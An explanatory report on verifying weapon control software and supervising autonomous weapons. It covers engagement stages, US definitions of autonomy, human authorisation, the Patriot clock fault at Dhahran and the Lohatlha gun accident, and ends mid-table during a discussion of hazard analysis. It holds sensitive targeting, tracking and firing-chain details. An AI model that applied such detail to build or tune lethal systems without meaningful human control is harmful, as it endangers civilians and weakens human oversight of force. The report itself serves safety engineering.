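# Verifying weapon control software and supervising autonomous weapons

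## What weapon control software does and who supervises it

Weapon control software is software that processes sensor data, tracks and classifies targets, aims a weapon, or permits or commands firing. It runs in naval guns, missile batteries, fighter aircraft, guided missiles and armed drones. In most of these, a person still picks the target, but weapons that select targets automatically have existed for decades. Michael Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded such weapons since the early 1980s. Horowitz is a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on the subject. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) cites an earlier count of at least 30 countries with defensive systems that fire automatically under human supervision.

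Automatic firing is usually used in air defence, because targets arrive fast and there is little else in the sky to mistake for them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that automatic engagement may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, rejects it for close combat on the ground, where a person in a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire.

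### One engagement, stage by stage

The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that forms a ship's last defence against missiles. The US Navy, quoted by Saxon, says it autonomously performs "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". Larger systems divide similar work among several computers and people.

As an illustration, suppose a warship carries its radar 20 metres above the water, and a missile approaches 5 metres above the waves at 300 metres a second. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is within about 4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometres. It then reaches the ship in roughly 90 seconds, and every stage has to fit into that time.

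The first step is detection. The radar receives echoes from waves, rain and birds as well as from the missile. The software compares each echo with the background around it and reports a detection when the echo stands out by more than a set margin. A smaller margin allows the software to detect the missile earlier but causes more false detections. A person may choose which sectors to search and adjust the sensitivity.

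A single radar detection gives little more than a position, so the software builds a track, which is a running estimate of where an object is and how it is moving. It predicts where each known object should appear on the next sweep, looks for a detection near that point, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. For example, if a missile is 20,000 metres away and closing at 300 metres a second, the software predicts a distance of 19,400 metres two seconds later. If the radar then measures 19,460 metres, correcting by half the difference gives a new estimate of 19,430 metres. The software usually waits for several matching detections before it declares a track. When two objects cross, it can assign the new detections to the wrong tracks. An operator can delete a false track, join two fragments of one track, or start a track by hand.

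The software classifies the track with a label such as friend, neutral, hostile or unknown. It weighs the object's speed, height, manoeuvre, any radar signal it emits, and its reply to an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A missing reply proves little, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or unpowered. A person can add information the software lacks, such as a flight schedule, a radio call to the pilot or a second opinion from another ship, and the operator may overrule the label.

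Threat ranking then sets the order in which the ship deals with its tracks. A simple measure is time to arrival, which is distance divided by closing speed. The missile, now 18 kilometres away, will arrive in 60 seconds. An aircraft 9 kilometres away and closing at 100 metres a second will take 90, so the missile ranks first although it is twice as far away. Real rankings also depend on what the object seems to be heading for and which weapon can reach it. The operator may reorder the list or assign a weapon.

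Before a weapon fires, the software checks whether an intercept is possible and whether the conditions for firing are met, for instance that the target is labeled hostile and the barrel points clear of the ship's own structure. It then either shows a recommendation and waits for approval, or fires unless someone stops it.

Guidance directs the shot to where the target will be. If a missile is 1,500 metres away and flying straight at the gun at 300 metres a second, a shell averaging 1,000 metres a second takes about 1.15 seconds to reach it, and the missile covers nearly 350 metres in that time. An interceptor missile corrects its course in flight, using commands from the ship or its own sensor. A person can cut short a burst of gunfire, but can call off an interceptor only if its design includes a link for doing so.

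The last step is assessment, in which the software checks whether the track has vanished, broken up or kept coming, and then proposes another shot or moves to the next target. It can mistake falling debris for a live missile, or count a surviving missile as destroyed. The operator may order a second shot or cease fire.

An error in an early stage carries through all the later ones. If the software misclassifies an airliner as hostile, the later stages may rank it, aim at it and assess the hit without any miscalculation.

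### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

American policy classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a model of aircraft does not.

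A semi-autonomous weapon may automatically find and track targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the munition, provided that the operator still chooses the targets.

The close-in gun shows how one weapon can belong to both categories. In manual mode the operator chooses a track and orders fire, which makes the gun semi-autonomous. When more missiles approach than a crew can handle one by one, Horowitz told Schneider, an operator can switch on the algorithm, and the gun then targets and hits them automatically. The barrel, radar and most of the code are the same in both modes, and the switch controls whether the result of the firing calculation goes to a screen or to the trigger. In automatic mode no person filters out wrong labels before the gun fires, so the classification code has to meet a higher standard than if it only aided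 a human decision. The directive's rules on senior approval therefore count a weapon with both modes as autonomous, though they exempt some supervised defensive weapons from that approval.

A radar-seeking missile is harder to classify. A pilot launches it towards the place where they believe an enemy radar is. On the way, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar signal and homes in on the source. Nobody controls it after launch, and Horowitz pointed out that the radar might stand on a school or a hospital. The Department of Defense nevertheless lists such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. The classification therefore depends on what the pilot knew and intended at launch. If the pilot fired the same missile into an area to hit any radar of a given type,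 it would count as autonomous under the directive's own wording, because a type of target is not a selected target.

Israel's Harpy works in roughly that second way. The munition loiters over a wide area, detects enemy radars and dives on them. Saxon observes that the last human decision is to launch it. The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told him that there was always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets and that current systems had no loitering mode. However, the company's promotional material described a weapon that loitered for hours and attacked autonomously.

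Jamming can also force the change. Horowitz described Ukrainian drones that use an algorithm to continue to the target when interference cuts the pilot's link in the last kilometre. Such a drone fits the semi-autonomous definition if it continues towards the vehicle its pilot had already chosen, but not if it chooses a vehicle from a stored library of permitted targets. The two cases would look alike from the ground.

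Saxon concludes that the line is becoming "a distinction without a difference". The definitions are now under official review. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement seems to have been published by early October. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues for a definition that treats the whole chain of software from sensor to shot as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

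### Authorising and supervising

An authorising operator must approve each engagement before it starts. A supervising operator watches a weapon that can fire by itself, and is able to stop it. Military writers call the first operator "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". If the operator hesitates, a weapon that needs authorisation holds fire, while one that is only supervised shoots.

American policy does not require an operator in the loop, though many people believe it does. The phrase never appeared in the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. The 2023 edition asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz adds that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Separate guidance, tied to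 treaty obligations, governs how far a person takes part in a decision to use force.

Official thinking has begun to move towards having humans supervise actions that AI initiates. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that includes, in a chapter on the future of targeting, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. A Pentagon official responded to questions about the doctrine by saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is consistent with the doctrine for now, but would no longer be if the armed forces fielded such systems for those decisions.

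Human approval does not guarantee a correct target. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos had radio intercepts, reports from snipers with high-power scopes and confirmation from a machine-gun team, all of which pointed to the enemy. He authorised fire, his men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He still wants a person to make the decision, and thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. This is a single case from ground combat and did not involve an automatic weapon, but it shows that an operator's approval is only as good a check as the information behind it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or lack of output without adequate checking, weakens the check further when that information comes from the weapon's own software.

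### Faults, failures and the two kinds of checking

A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results when conditions trigger it. Suppose a gun's software smooths a target's bearing by averaging the last two readings. For readings of 40 and 42 degrees, it correctly gives 41. For a target crossing due north, with readings of 359 and 1, it gives 180, and the gun swings to face the opposite way. The fault has been there since a programmer wrote the line, but it causes a failure only when a target crosses north, so no number of test firings to the east will reveal it.

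Saxon points out that software fails because of mistakes in the code or design errors that make separate systems interact badly, rather than breaking as a mechanical part does. The Department of Defense defines "failure" more broadly, as any loss of intended function, and its list of causes includes human error, jamming, decoys and coding errors. Under that definition, a weapon can fail even when every line of code does what its programmer meant.

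Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means showing that a system which meets them does what its users need in real conditions. Suppose a gun is required to treat anything closing faster than 150 metres a second as hostile. Software that does exactly this passes verification, even if the gun then fires on a friendly jet returning at 200 metres a second. Only validation could expose this error, because the requirement itself is wrong.

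### Two harms that pull against each other

That jet would be the victim of an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that the operator or commander did not intend to attack. The opposite harm is failing to fire at a real threat. Most industrial machines are safe when stopped, but a gun that stops during a missile attack leaves the crew exposed. The Department of Defense recognises this in its definition of failure, which requires an acceptable level of risk and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

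The conflict arises wherever software makes a yes-or-no decision from a measurement. For example, a classifier might have two settings. The eager setting labels 99 per cent of missiles and 2 per cent of harmless objects as hostile, while the cautious setting labels 90 per cent of missiles and 0.1 per cent of harmless objects as hostile. The table shows the expected results of these invented rates in a tense month with 2,000 harmless tracks and 2 missiles, and in a mass attack with 40 missiles and 5 friendly aircraft nearby.

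| Situation | Setting | Missiles missed | Harmless objects labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense month | Eager | 0.02 | 40 |
| Tense month | Cautious | 0.2 | 2 |
| Mass attack | Eager | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mass attack | Cautious | 4 | 0.005 |

The eager setting would be intolerable during the tense month on a gun that fires automatically, while the cautious one could lose the ship in the mass attack. No single setting suits both situations, which is one reason crews need modes to switch between, and why a weapon left in the wrong mode is dangerous even with flawless code. A better classifier can reduce both harms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

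### The order of the work

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

Engineers begin by identifying hazards, the states of the system that can lead to death, injury or damage, such as a gun in automatic mode with a friendly helicopter in its arc of fire. They derive safety requirements from these hazards, then check the code against those requirements by review, automated analysis and, in places, formal verification, which is mathematical proof or exhaustive automated checking that a program has a stated property. They then test the complete weapon, because sensors, computers, gun and crew can interact in ways that engineers cannot predict from reading the code.

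Some faults will survive all of this, so designers add automatic stops. An interlock blocks firing unless set conditions hold. Runtime assurance uses a simple, separately verified monitor that checks the complex system during use and overrides it when it nears a set limit. The operator is a further safeguard, but needs a clear view of the situation, a working control and enough time to use it. Finally, officials decide whether the evidence justifies fielding the weapon. They often use an assurance case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Directive 3000.09 also prescribes its own reviews and tests.

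## How faults get into weapon control software

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot air-defence missiles, stationed nearby to protect the air base, never fired because its software was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The main official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO (then the General Accounting Office). GAO staff examined the tracking programs and checked the Army's correction by doing the key calculations themselves.

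### A tenth of a second in binary

The Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud, the software predicts where that object should appear next and processes only the echoes from the range gate, a region around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the software accepts it as a Scud and keeps tracking it; otherwise, it discards the detection as false. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in that time shifts the predicted position.

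The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits run 0.000110011001100… without end, but the Patriot's registers, which held numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits.

Computer scientist Robert Skeel showed in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that GAO's figures fit a value of one tenth cut off 23 digits after the binary point. The smallest step at that precision is 1/8,388,608. One tenth equals 838,860.8 of those steps, and the computer dropped the 0.8. Each tenth-of-a-second tick was therefore short by 0.8 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.000000095 of a second. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, and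 the shortfall grows to about 0.34 seconds.

The range gate shifts by that error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, which gives a shift of 576 metres. However, GAO's table lists 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, and GAO does not explain the difference.

| Hours running | Clock ticks | Time error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) | Shift as share of gate width |
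|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 | 250% |

The percentages come from Israeli crews, who had measured a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. If 55 metres is 20 per cent, the gate was about 275 metres wide. A target that starts in the centre reaches the edge once the gate has shifted by half its width, and Patriot officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud beyond that point. The battery's gate had shifted that far after about 20 hours. By 100 hours it had shifted by two and a half times its width, so the system would not have tracked the Scud whether the shift was 576 or 687 metres.

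The crew had no way to notice the fault. Saǧlam (2016) writes in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student paper based on congressional and press accounts, that the operators were expecting the missile because a unit ahead of them had tracked it as it passed. Their own displays showed no sign of it.

### Why the errors did not cancel

A clock that is a third of a second slow should not upset tracking by itself. Tracking depends only on the time between two radar pulses, and two readings from the same slow clock are wrong by almost the same amount. If the radar sends two pulses one second apart after 100 hours, and the software converts both times with the shortened tenth, each time is 0.34 seconds early. The interval between them is wrong by only about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres.

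Skeel traced the error to an incomplete modification of the program. Programmers had written the software in assembly language some 20 years earlier, and the Army had modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The subroutine was needed in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The software therefore calculated intervals by subtracting a time converted the old way from a time converted the new way. In the example of two pulses one second apart, it would calculate an interval of 1.34 seconds and place the gate more than half a kilometre too far along the missile's path.

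If Skeel is right, the old conversion became dangerous because the program was only partly updated, and it would have been harmless if used throughout. Haste may have contributed. Saǧlam cites congressional testimony that in 1990 the Army and Raytheon, the manufacturer, took less than a week to assess and incorporate the change that let the Patriot intercept Scuds. The program had more than a million lines. Skeel does not name his informants, and GAO does not mention a partial update. Still, his account explains why an error in the total running time affected a calculation that needed only a short interval, which GAO does not explain.

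In *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) reports that the engineer Martyn Thomas asked the same question. Ladkin answers that the Patriot had two design faults: it converted the clock value badly, and it used time since start-up where a shorter interval would have worked. Correcting either would have been enough, so he finds no purely causal reason to rank one above the other. His analysis also describes an interceptor missing the Scud, whereas GAO found that the battery never engaged it.

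No recording exists of the battery's performance that night. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Investigators therefore reconstructed the failure from the code, the running time and the Israeli measurements. No one can show that a correct range gate would have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, and later testimony to Congress suggested that the success rate might have been below ten per cent.

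### Two weeks of warning

Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software. Officials there thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February.

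However, they did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless, although the calculation is simple. A shift of 20 per cent in eight hours is 2.5 per cent an hour, which reaches 50 per cent in 20 hours. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said new software was coming, but it did not specify a number of hours. Officials told GAO that they saw no need for more detail because they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets.

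A specific number of hours would have been useful, because crews could already correct the error by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Saǧlam suggests a forced restart after 15 hours, when the shift would be 37.5 per cent, though he notes that military experts would have to choose the interval. At Dhahran, one restart a day would have cut the error by three quarters, but the battery would still have been unable to track a Scud for the last few hours before each restart.

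According to Saǧlam, cassettes carrying the corrected software left the United States on 23 February, without the highest delivery priority, and reached Riyadh the next day. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in a war. Each battery also had to shut down for at least an hour or two to install a new version.

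### Classes of fault and the checks that find them

Several kinds of fault contributed to the failure at Dhahran. Distinguishing them helps engineers choose checks, because a check that finds one kind well can miss another completely.

An arithmetic fault occurs when a formula is correct on paper but fails when the computer calculates it, because of rounding, overflow or division by zero. The Patriot's truncated value of 0.1, used to convert clock ticks to seconds, is an example. Ordinary test firings are unlikely to reveal such a fault because a freshly started system works well. A reviewer could have found it by multiplying the error per tick by the longest expected run, and analysis software can do similar calculations for every variable in a program. Testers can also start the clock at 3,600,000 ticks instead of waiting 100 hours. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look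 for other effects of long running.

The Patriot also had an outdated requirement. Its designers expected it to be used in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They also expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, to avoid detection. After four hours the time error is 0.014 seconds, and a target at that speed travels about 9 metres in that time. In Saudi Arabia the battery ran in one place for days and faced missiles two and a half times as fast.

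Ladkin points out that GAO does not say whether the written requirements set a limit on running time. If they did, the software could have met every requirement despite this fault. Engineers can catch an outdated requirement during validation if they find out how crews actually use the weapon and review their assumptions whenever it is given a new type of target or sent somewhere new. The Project Office could have begun by asking each battery's crew how long their system had been running.

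Interface and configuration faults arise when parts that work correctly on their own use different units, formats, versions or settings. The Patriot's two time conversions were such a fault, because either would have worked if the whole program had used it. A search for every place that converts clock time would probably have exposed the mismatch, as would a test that converted the same clock time in each part of the program and compared the results.

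A wrong setting can cause as much harm as a coding error. In April 1999 a Titan launcher left an American Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a constant in the launcher's flight software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, uses this loss, in which no component wore out or broke, to argue that accident models designed for hardware failures are less useful for systems that rely heavily on software. The most direct check for such a fault is to compare the values loaded into the vehicle with the approved ones, then run a simulation with the exact file that will fly.

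Timing and concurrency faults make a result depend on when or in what order separate tasks run. American engineers found one in the early 1980s while testing an experimental F-16 fighter with three flight-control computers. The computers compared results so that two could outvote a faulty third. Each ran on its own clock, so they read the sensors at slightly different moments. On one flight these differences, together with sensor noise, grew until each computer marked the other two as failed, although all three were working. The designers had not planned for two failures at once, and the backup system did not take over. The pilot flew home on a single computer.

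Repeating a test may never reproduce the order of events that triggers a fault like this. Model checking is better suited to finding such faults because a program explores every order of events that a model of the system allows. Engineers can also run the real computers together and put their clocks out of sync.

In a mode or state fault, the software does something reasonable for a situation other than the one the user believes it is in. American officials told the press that in December 2001 an air controller in Afghanistan used a handheld satellite-navigation receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position, then changed its battery. When the receiver restarted, it displayed its own position, and he passed those coordinates to a bomber. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

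The receiver had worked as its designers intended, so comparing the code with its specification would have found nothing wrong. Testers could have found the danger by cutting the power at each step of a target request and checking what the user saw next. A restart that clears old data would have helped the Patriot, but it can also erase information the operator still relies on.

Data can also be stale (once correct but now too old) or corrupt (changed in transit). On 3 June 1980, corrupt data caused displays at American nuclear command posts to show incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no attack. Investigators later found that a failed chip in a communications computer had put 2s where there should have been zeros in routine test messages.

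An error-detecting code, which lets the receiver recognise a message that has changed in transit, would probably have stopped the false count. A time stamp lets the receiver recognise old data. Testers can check whether software uses these protections properly by altering, delaying and dropping messages and watching how it responds. A paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) credits very conservative engineering with preventing the few false alarms in nuclear command systems from leading to a loss. That is an experienced engineer's judgement, and the officers who checked the sensors in 1980 also deserve some of the credit.

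These classes do not cover every way a weapon can misjudge a target. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 for both technical and human reasons. A classifier that learns from examples can also be wrong even when its code has no mistakes.

### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at the South African army's Lohatlha training centre. The official inquiry found that a mechanical part had broken, though writers often cite the accident as a software failure.

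Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the account that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament four days after the accident. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing north at targets on the ground. The gun at the eastern end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued. It then swung all the way to the left, so that it pointed along the line, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in one-eighth of a second. The burst killed nine soldiers and injured 15, with casualties at all seven other guns.

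The first newspaper reports were more dramatic than later accounts. In *9 killed in army horror*, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) described a gun that swung through a full circle and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while a "computer gremlin" prevented an officer from shutting it down. They reported that there were five guns at the site and that 11 people were injured. Three months later, in *Software acquitted*, Engelbrecht (2008) wrote that the gun swung 90 degrees and fired eight shells in two seconds.

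These figures cannot all be right. Hosken and colleagues give a firing rate of 550 rounds a minute, or about nine a second. At that rate a barrel fires roughly one round in an eighth of a second and needs about two seconds to fire 15 to 20. The minister's count is therefore consistent with Engelbrecht's duration, though neither account gives both. If the reported number of shots is correct, the reported burst length of one-eighth of a second is probably wrong.

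There was some reason to suspect the software. In an early ITWeb article, Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a defence company, recalled seeing one of these guns go out of control several times during upgrade trials in the 1990s. He had also heard that the manufacturer did not consider the model suitable for fully automatic control. He could not believe that the cause was purely mechanical, and he wanted investigators to examine the software for fire control and for the motors that moved the gun. In the same article, an army spokesman assumed the problem was mechanical, and a defence analyst said only that if a computer error was to blame, the reason might never come to light.

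Some writers soon stopped expressing doubt. Six days after the accident, *When Software Bugs Kill* (Rich, 2007) presented it as a software bug. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) mentioned a software glitch but put a question mark after it. On the same day, Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reported that Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, thought a jammed shell might have set off the ammunition and sent the turret spinning. He was also guessing, though he was right to expect a mechanical cause.

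By then the minister had told parliament that all eight guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims at a target and clamps the barrel so that it cannot move sideways. A computer holds the barrel within set boundaries only in electric mode. Computerised aiming was therefore supposed to be off, which cast doubt on the software theory but did not rule out an electronic fault.

The board of inquiry's finding came in January 2008. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that on gun 124 the connection had broken between the hand-motor actuator selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. Engelbrecht adds that the army and the police both cleared the software. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, which the trade site Army Technology identifies as spring pins. A technical committee led by independent engineers and scientists also learned that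 a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

The finding explains how the gun could swing, but not why it fired while pointing at its neighbours. Young told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which should have kept the gun within a safe arc and cut its power at the limit, seemed to be missing. He took this as a sign of negligence, but the board had found none. Outsiders could not easily judge between them without the whole report, which a ministry spokesman said the government was unlikely to release, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). An undated opposition statement, Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, shows that it was still secret under a later minister.

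A mechanical failure is nevertheless the best-supported explanation, because investigators found a broken part on the gun and the same damage on others. Nobody has publicly identified a line of code, a setting or a requirement that would have made the gun swing. At Dhahran, GAO could point to the instructions that caused the error and calculate the shift from the hours the battery had run. Anyone who cites an accident as a software failure should be able to identify the fault in similar detail, or else say that the cause is only suspected. Naming the wrong cause also leads to the wrong remedy. An inspection of the army's guns found ten sheared pins, which a review of the gun's code would have missed.

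## Finding the hazards and setting safety requirements

The order "The weapon must not harm the wrong people" is reasonable but too vague to test. A safety team has to work out how the weapon could harm them. For each way, the team then writes a requirement, and a test or calculation must be able to show whether the weapon meets it.

The team begins with the accidents it wants to prevent. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) lists nine broad ones. Two of them, inadvertent firing and firing upon unintended targets, concern the people in front of the gun. In an inadvertent firing, the gun goes off when nobody wants it to, but a gun can also hit an unintended target when it fires at the moment the operator wanted.

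A hypothetical gun turret guards the gate of a military base. Video from its camera reaches the operator's screen in a distant shelter 0.4 seconds late. Software follows every person and vehicle in view, gives each a track number, marks the most threatening one on the screen and keeps the barrel pointed at it. The operator throws an arming switch, which closes a relay in the firing circuit, and then consents by holding down a trigger. While the trigger is down, the console sends a consent message ten times a second. Each message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, and the software commands fire as long as the messages keep coming.

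### A fault tree for firing without consent

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event. The analyst writes that event at the top, lists what could directly cause it, and does the same for each cause until the events are simple enough to estimate or prevent. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that have to occur together. The turret team starts from "the gun fires without valid consent", and takes valid consent to mean that the operator is pressing the trigger.

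```
Gun fires without valid consent
  OR -- a round ignites in the hot barrel
  OR -- a short circuit feeds the firing mechanism directly
  OR -- both of these:
        AND -- the arming relay is closed
        AND -- the software commands fire without consent
                 OR -- the trigger contact sticks
                 OR -- interference turns another message into a consent
                 OR -- an old consent is still in memory
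                 OR -- a maintenance routine runs in combat mode
```

In the tree, either the hot round or the short circuit can fire the gun on its own, so the team looks at them first. The four events at the bottom can fire it only if a relay is also closed.

Suppose that on any quiet day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the relay has stuck closed and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false fire command. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10 million. But during an engagement the operator has closed the relay on purpose, so the chance that a false command fires the gun is 1 in 10,000. The protection also disappears if a designer later lets the fire-control computer operate the relay, because one fault could then both close the relay and send the command.

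The team can use records of similar switches to estimate how often a trigger contact sticks, but it has no such records for the maintenance routine. The Department of Defense (2023) lists kinds of software failure that the team can include in a tree, such as performing a function in the wrong state, at the wrong time or in the wrong order. Their likelihood depends on how easily developers and testers can detect the underlying defect, whether anything controls the failure, and how rigorous the tests are, but these factors do not give the team a probability to multiply.

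### The same turret as a control loop

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether or not any part has broken. The Department of Defense's 2025 test guidebook describes STPA in four steps. The team names the losses and hazards it wants to avoid, diagrams who or what controls what, lists the unsafe commands, and works out how each could come about.

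The drawing for the turret has three levels. Commands go down and information comes back up.

```
               OPERATOR
  arm, consent,   |   ^   video, target marker,
  stop            v   |   gun status
           CONTROL SOFTWARE
  aim, fire,      |   ^   camera images,
  cease fire      v   |   barrel angle
            GUN AND CAMERA
```

A command can be unsafe because someone gives it or withholds it, because it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or ends too soon. The team checks every command in the drawing for each of these possibilities.

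| Command | Given | Withheld | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's consent | The marked person is a farmer | An attacker reaches the gate | The software has just changed target | The trigger stays down after the attacker falls |
| Software's fire command | No current consent exists | Consent exists and the attack is real | The barrel is still swinging | The burst continues as a bystander crosses |
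| Operator's stop | A sleeve catches the button during an attack | The operator has not seen the marker move | The message waits behind video traffic | The gun resumes when the operator lets go |

The mistimed consent leads to a hazard that is missing from the fault tree. Suppose the marker is on an armed man, track 17, and a farmer, track 18, starts running towards the gate. The software ranks the farmer as the greater threat, moves the marker to him and swings the barrel 6 degrees, which takes 0.1 seconds at 60 degrees a second. The operator's screen is 0.4 seconds behind, so it still shows the marker on the armed man when the operator presses the trigger 0.2 seconds after the switch. The message arrives 0.1 seconds later. It contains the word "consent" but no track number, so the gun fires at the farmer, 0.1 seconds before the marker moves on the operator's screen.

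Every part has worked as its designers intended, and the operator was pressing the trigger, so the consent was valid by the tree's definition. The coincidence is not especially unlikely. If the operator presses the trigger 0.1 seconds before the switch, the press arrives just as the target changes. If an operator needs half a second to notice that the marker has moved and hold back, presses up to 0.9 seconds after the switch are also dangerous. The dangerous window therefore lasts one second, and with six target changes a minute, a press at a random moment has a 1 in 10 chance of falling inside such a window.

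A fault tree can include this hazard once somebody has thought of it, either as a new branch or in a separate tree for firing on unintended targets. STPA has an advantage here because its list of timing errors leads the team to look for the hazard, whereas a fault tree depends more on which top event the analyst chooses.

There is some evidence that STPA finds problems other reviews miss. In a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023), which the Department of Defense summarises, experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft that was flown by a neural network and had already passed its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handovers between human and machine, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The summary mentions no comparison team using another method for the same length of time, so the team may have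 found some of the 50 issues because experts looked again rather than because they used STPA. According to the guidebook, results also vary widely with the skill of the people involved, and STPA does not itself produce a probability or a severity.

### How much checking the software needs

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, is the American military standard for deciding how much effort a hazard deserves. For hardware, a team combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. For software, the standard replaces likelihood with how much control the software has, because determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data".

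Severity has four categories. A catastrophic accident could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical accident could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage or cause a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal accident could cause lost working days or a loss of at least $100,000, and a negligible accident would cause less harm than that. Any hazard in which the turret could shoot the wrong person is catastrophic, because one death is enough for that category.

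The team then assigns each software function to one of five control categories. The matrix combines the control category with the severity category to give a software criticality index. Functions rated 1 require the most work.

| Software control category | What limits the harm from a software error | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | No planned way to detect the error and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
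| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards have time to act, or a display prompts immediate operator action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
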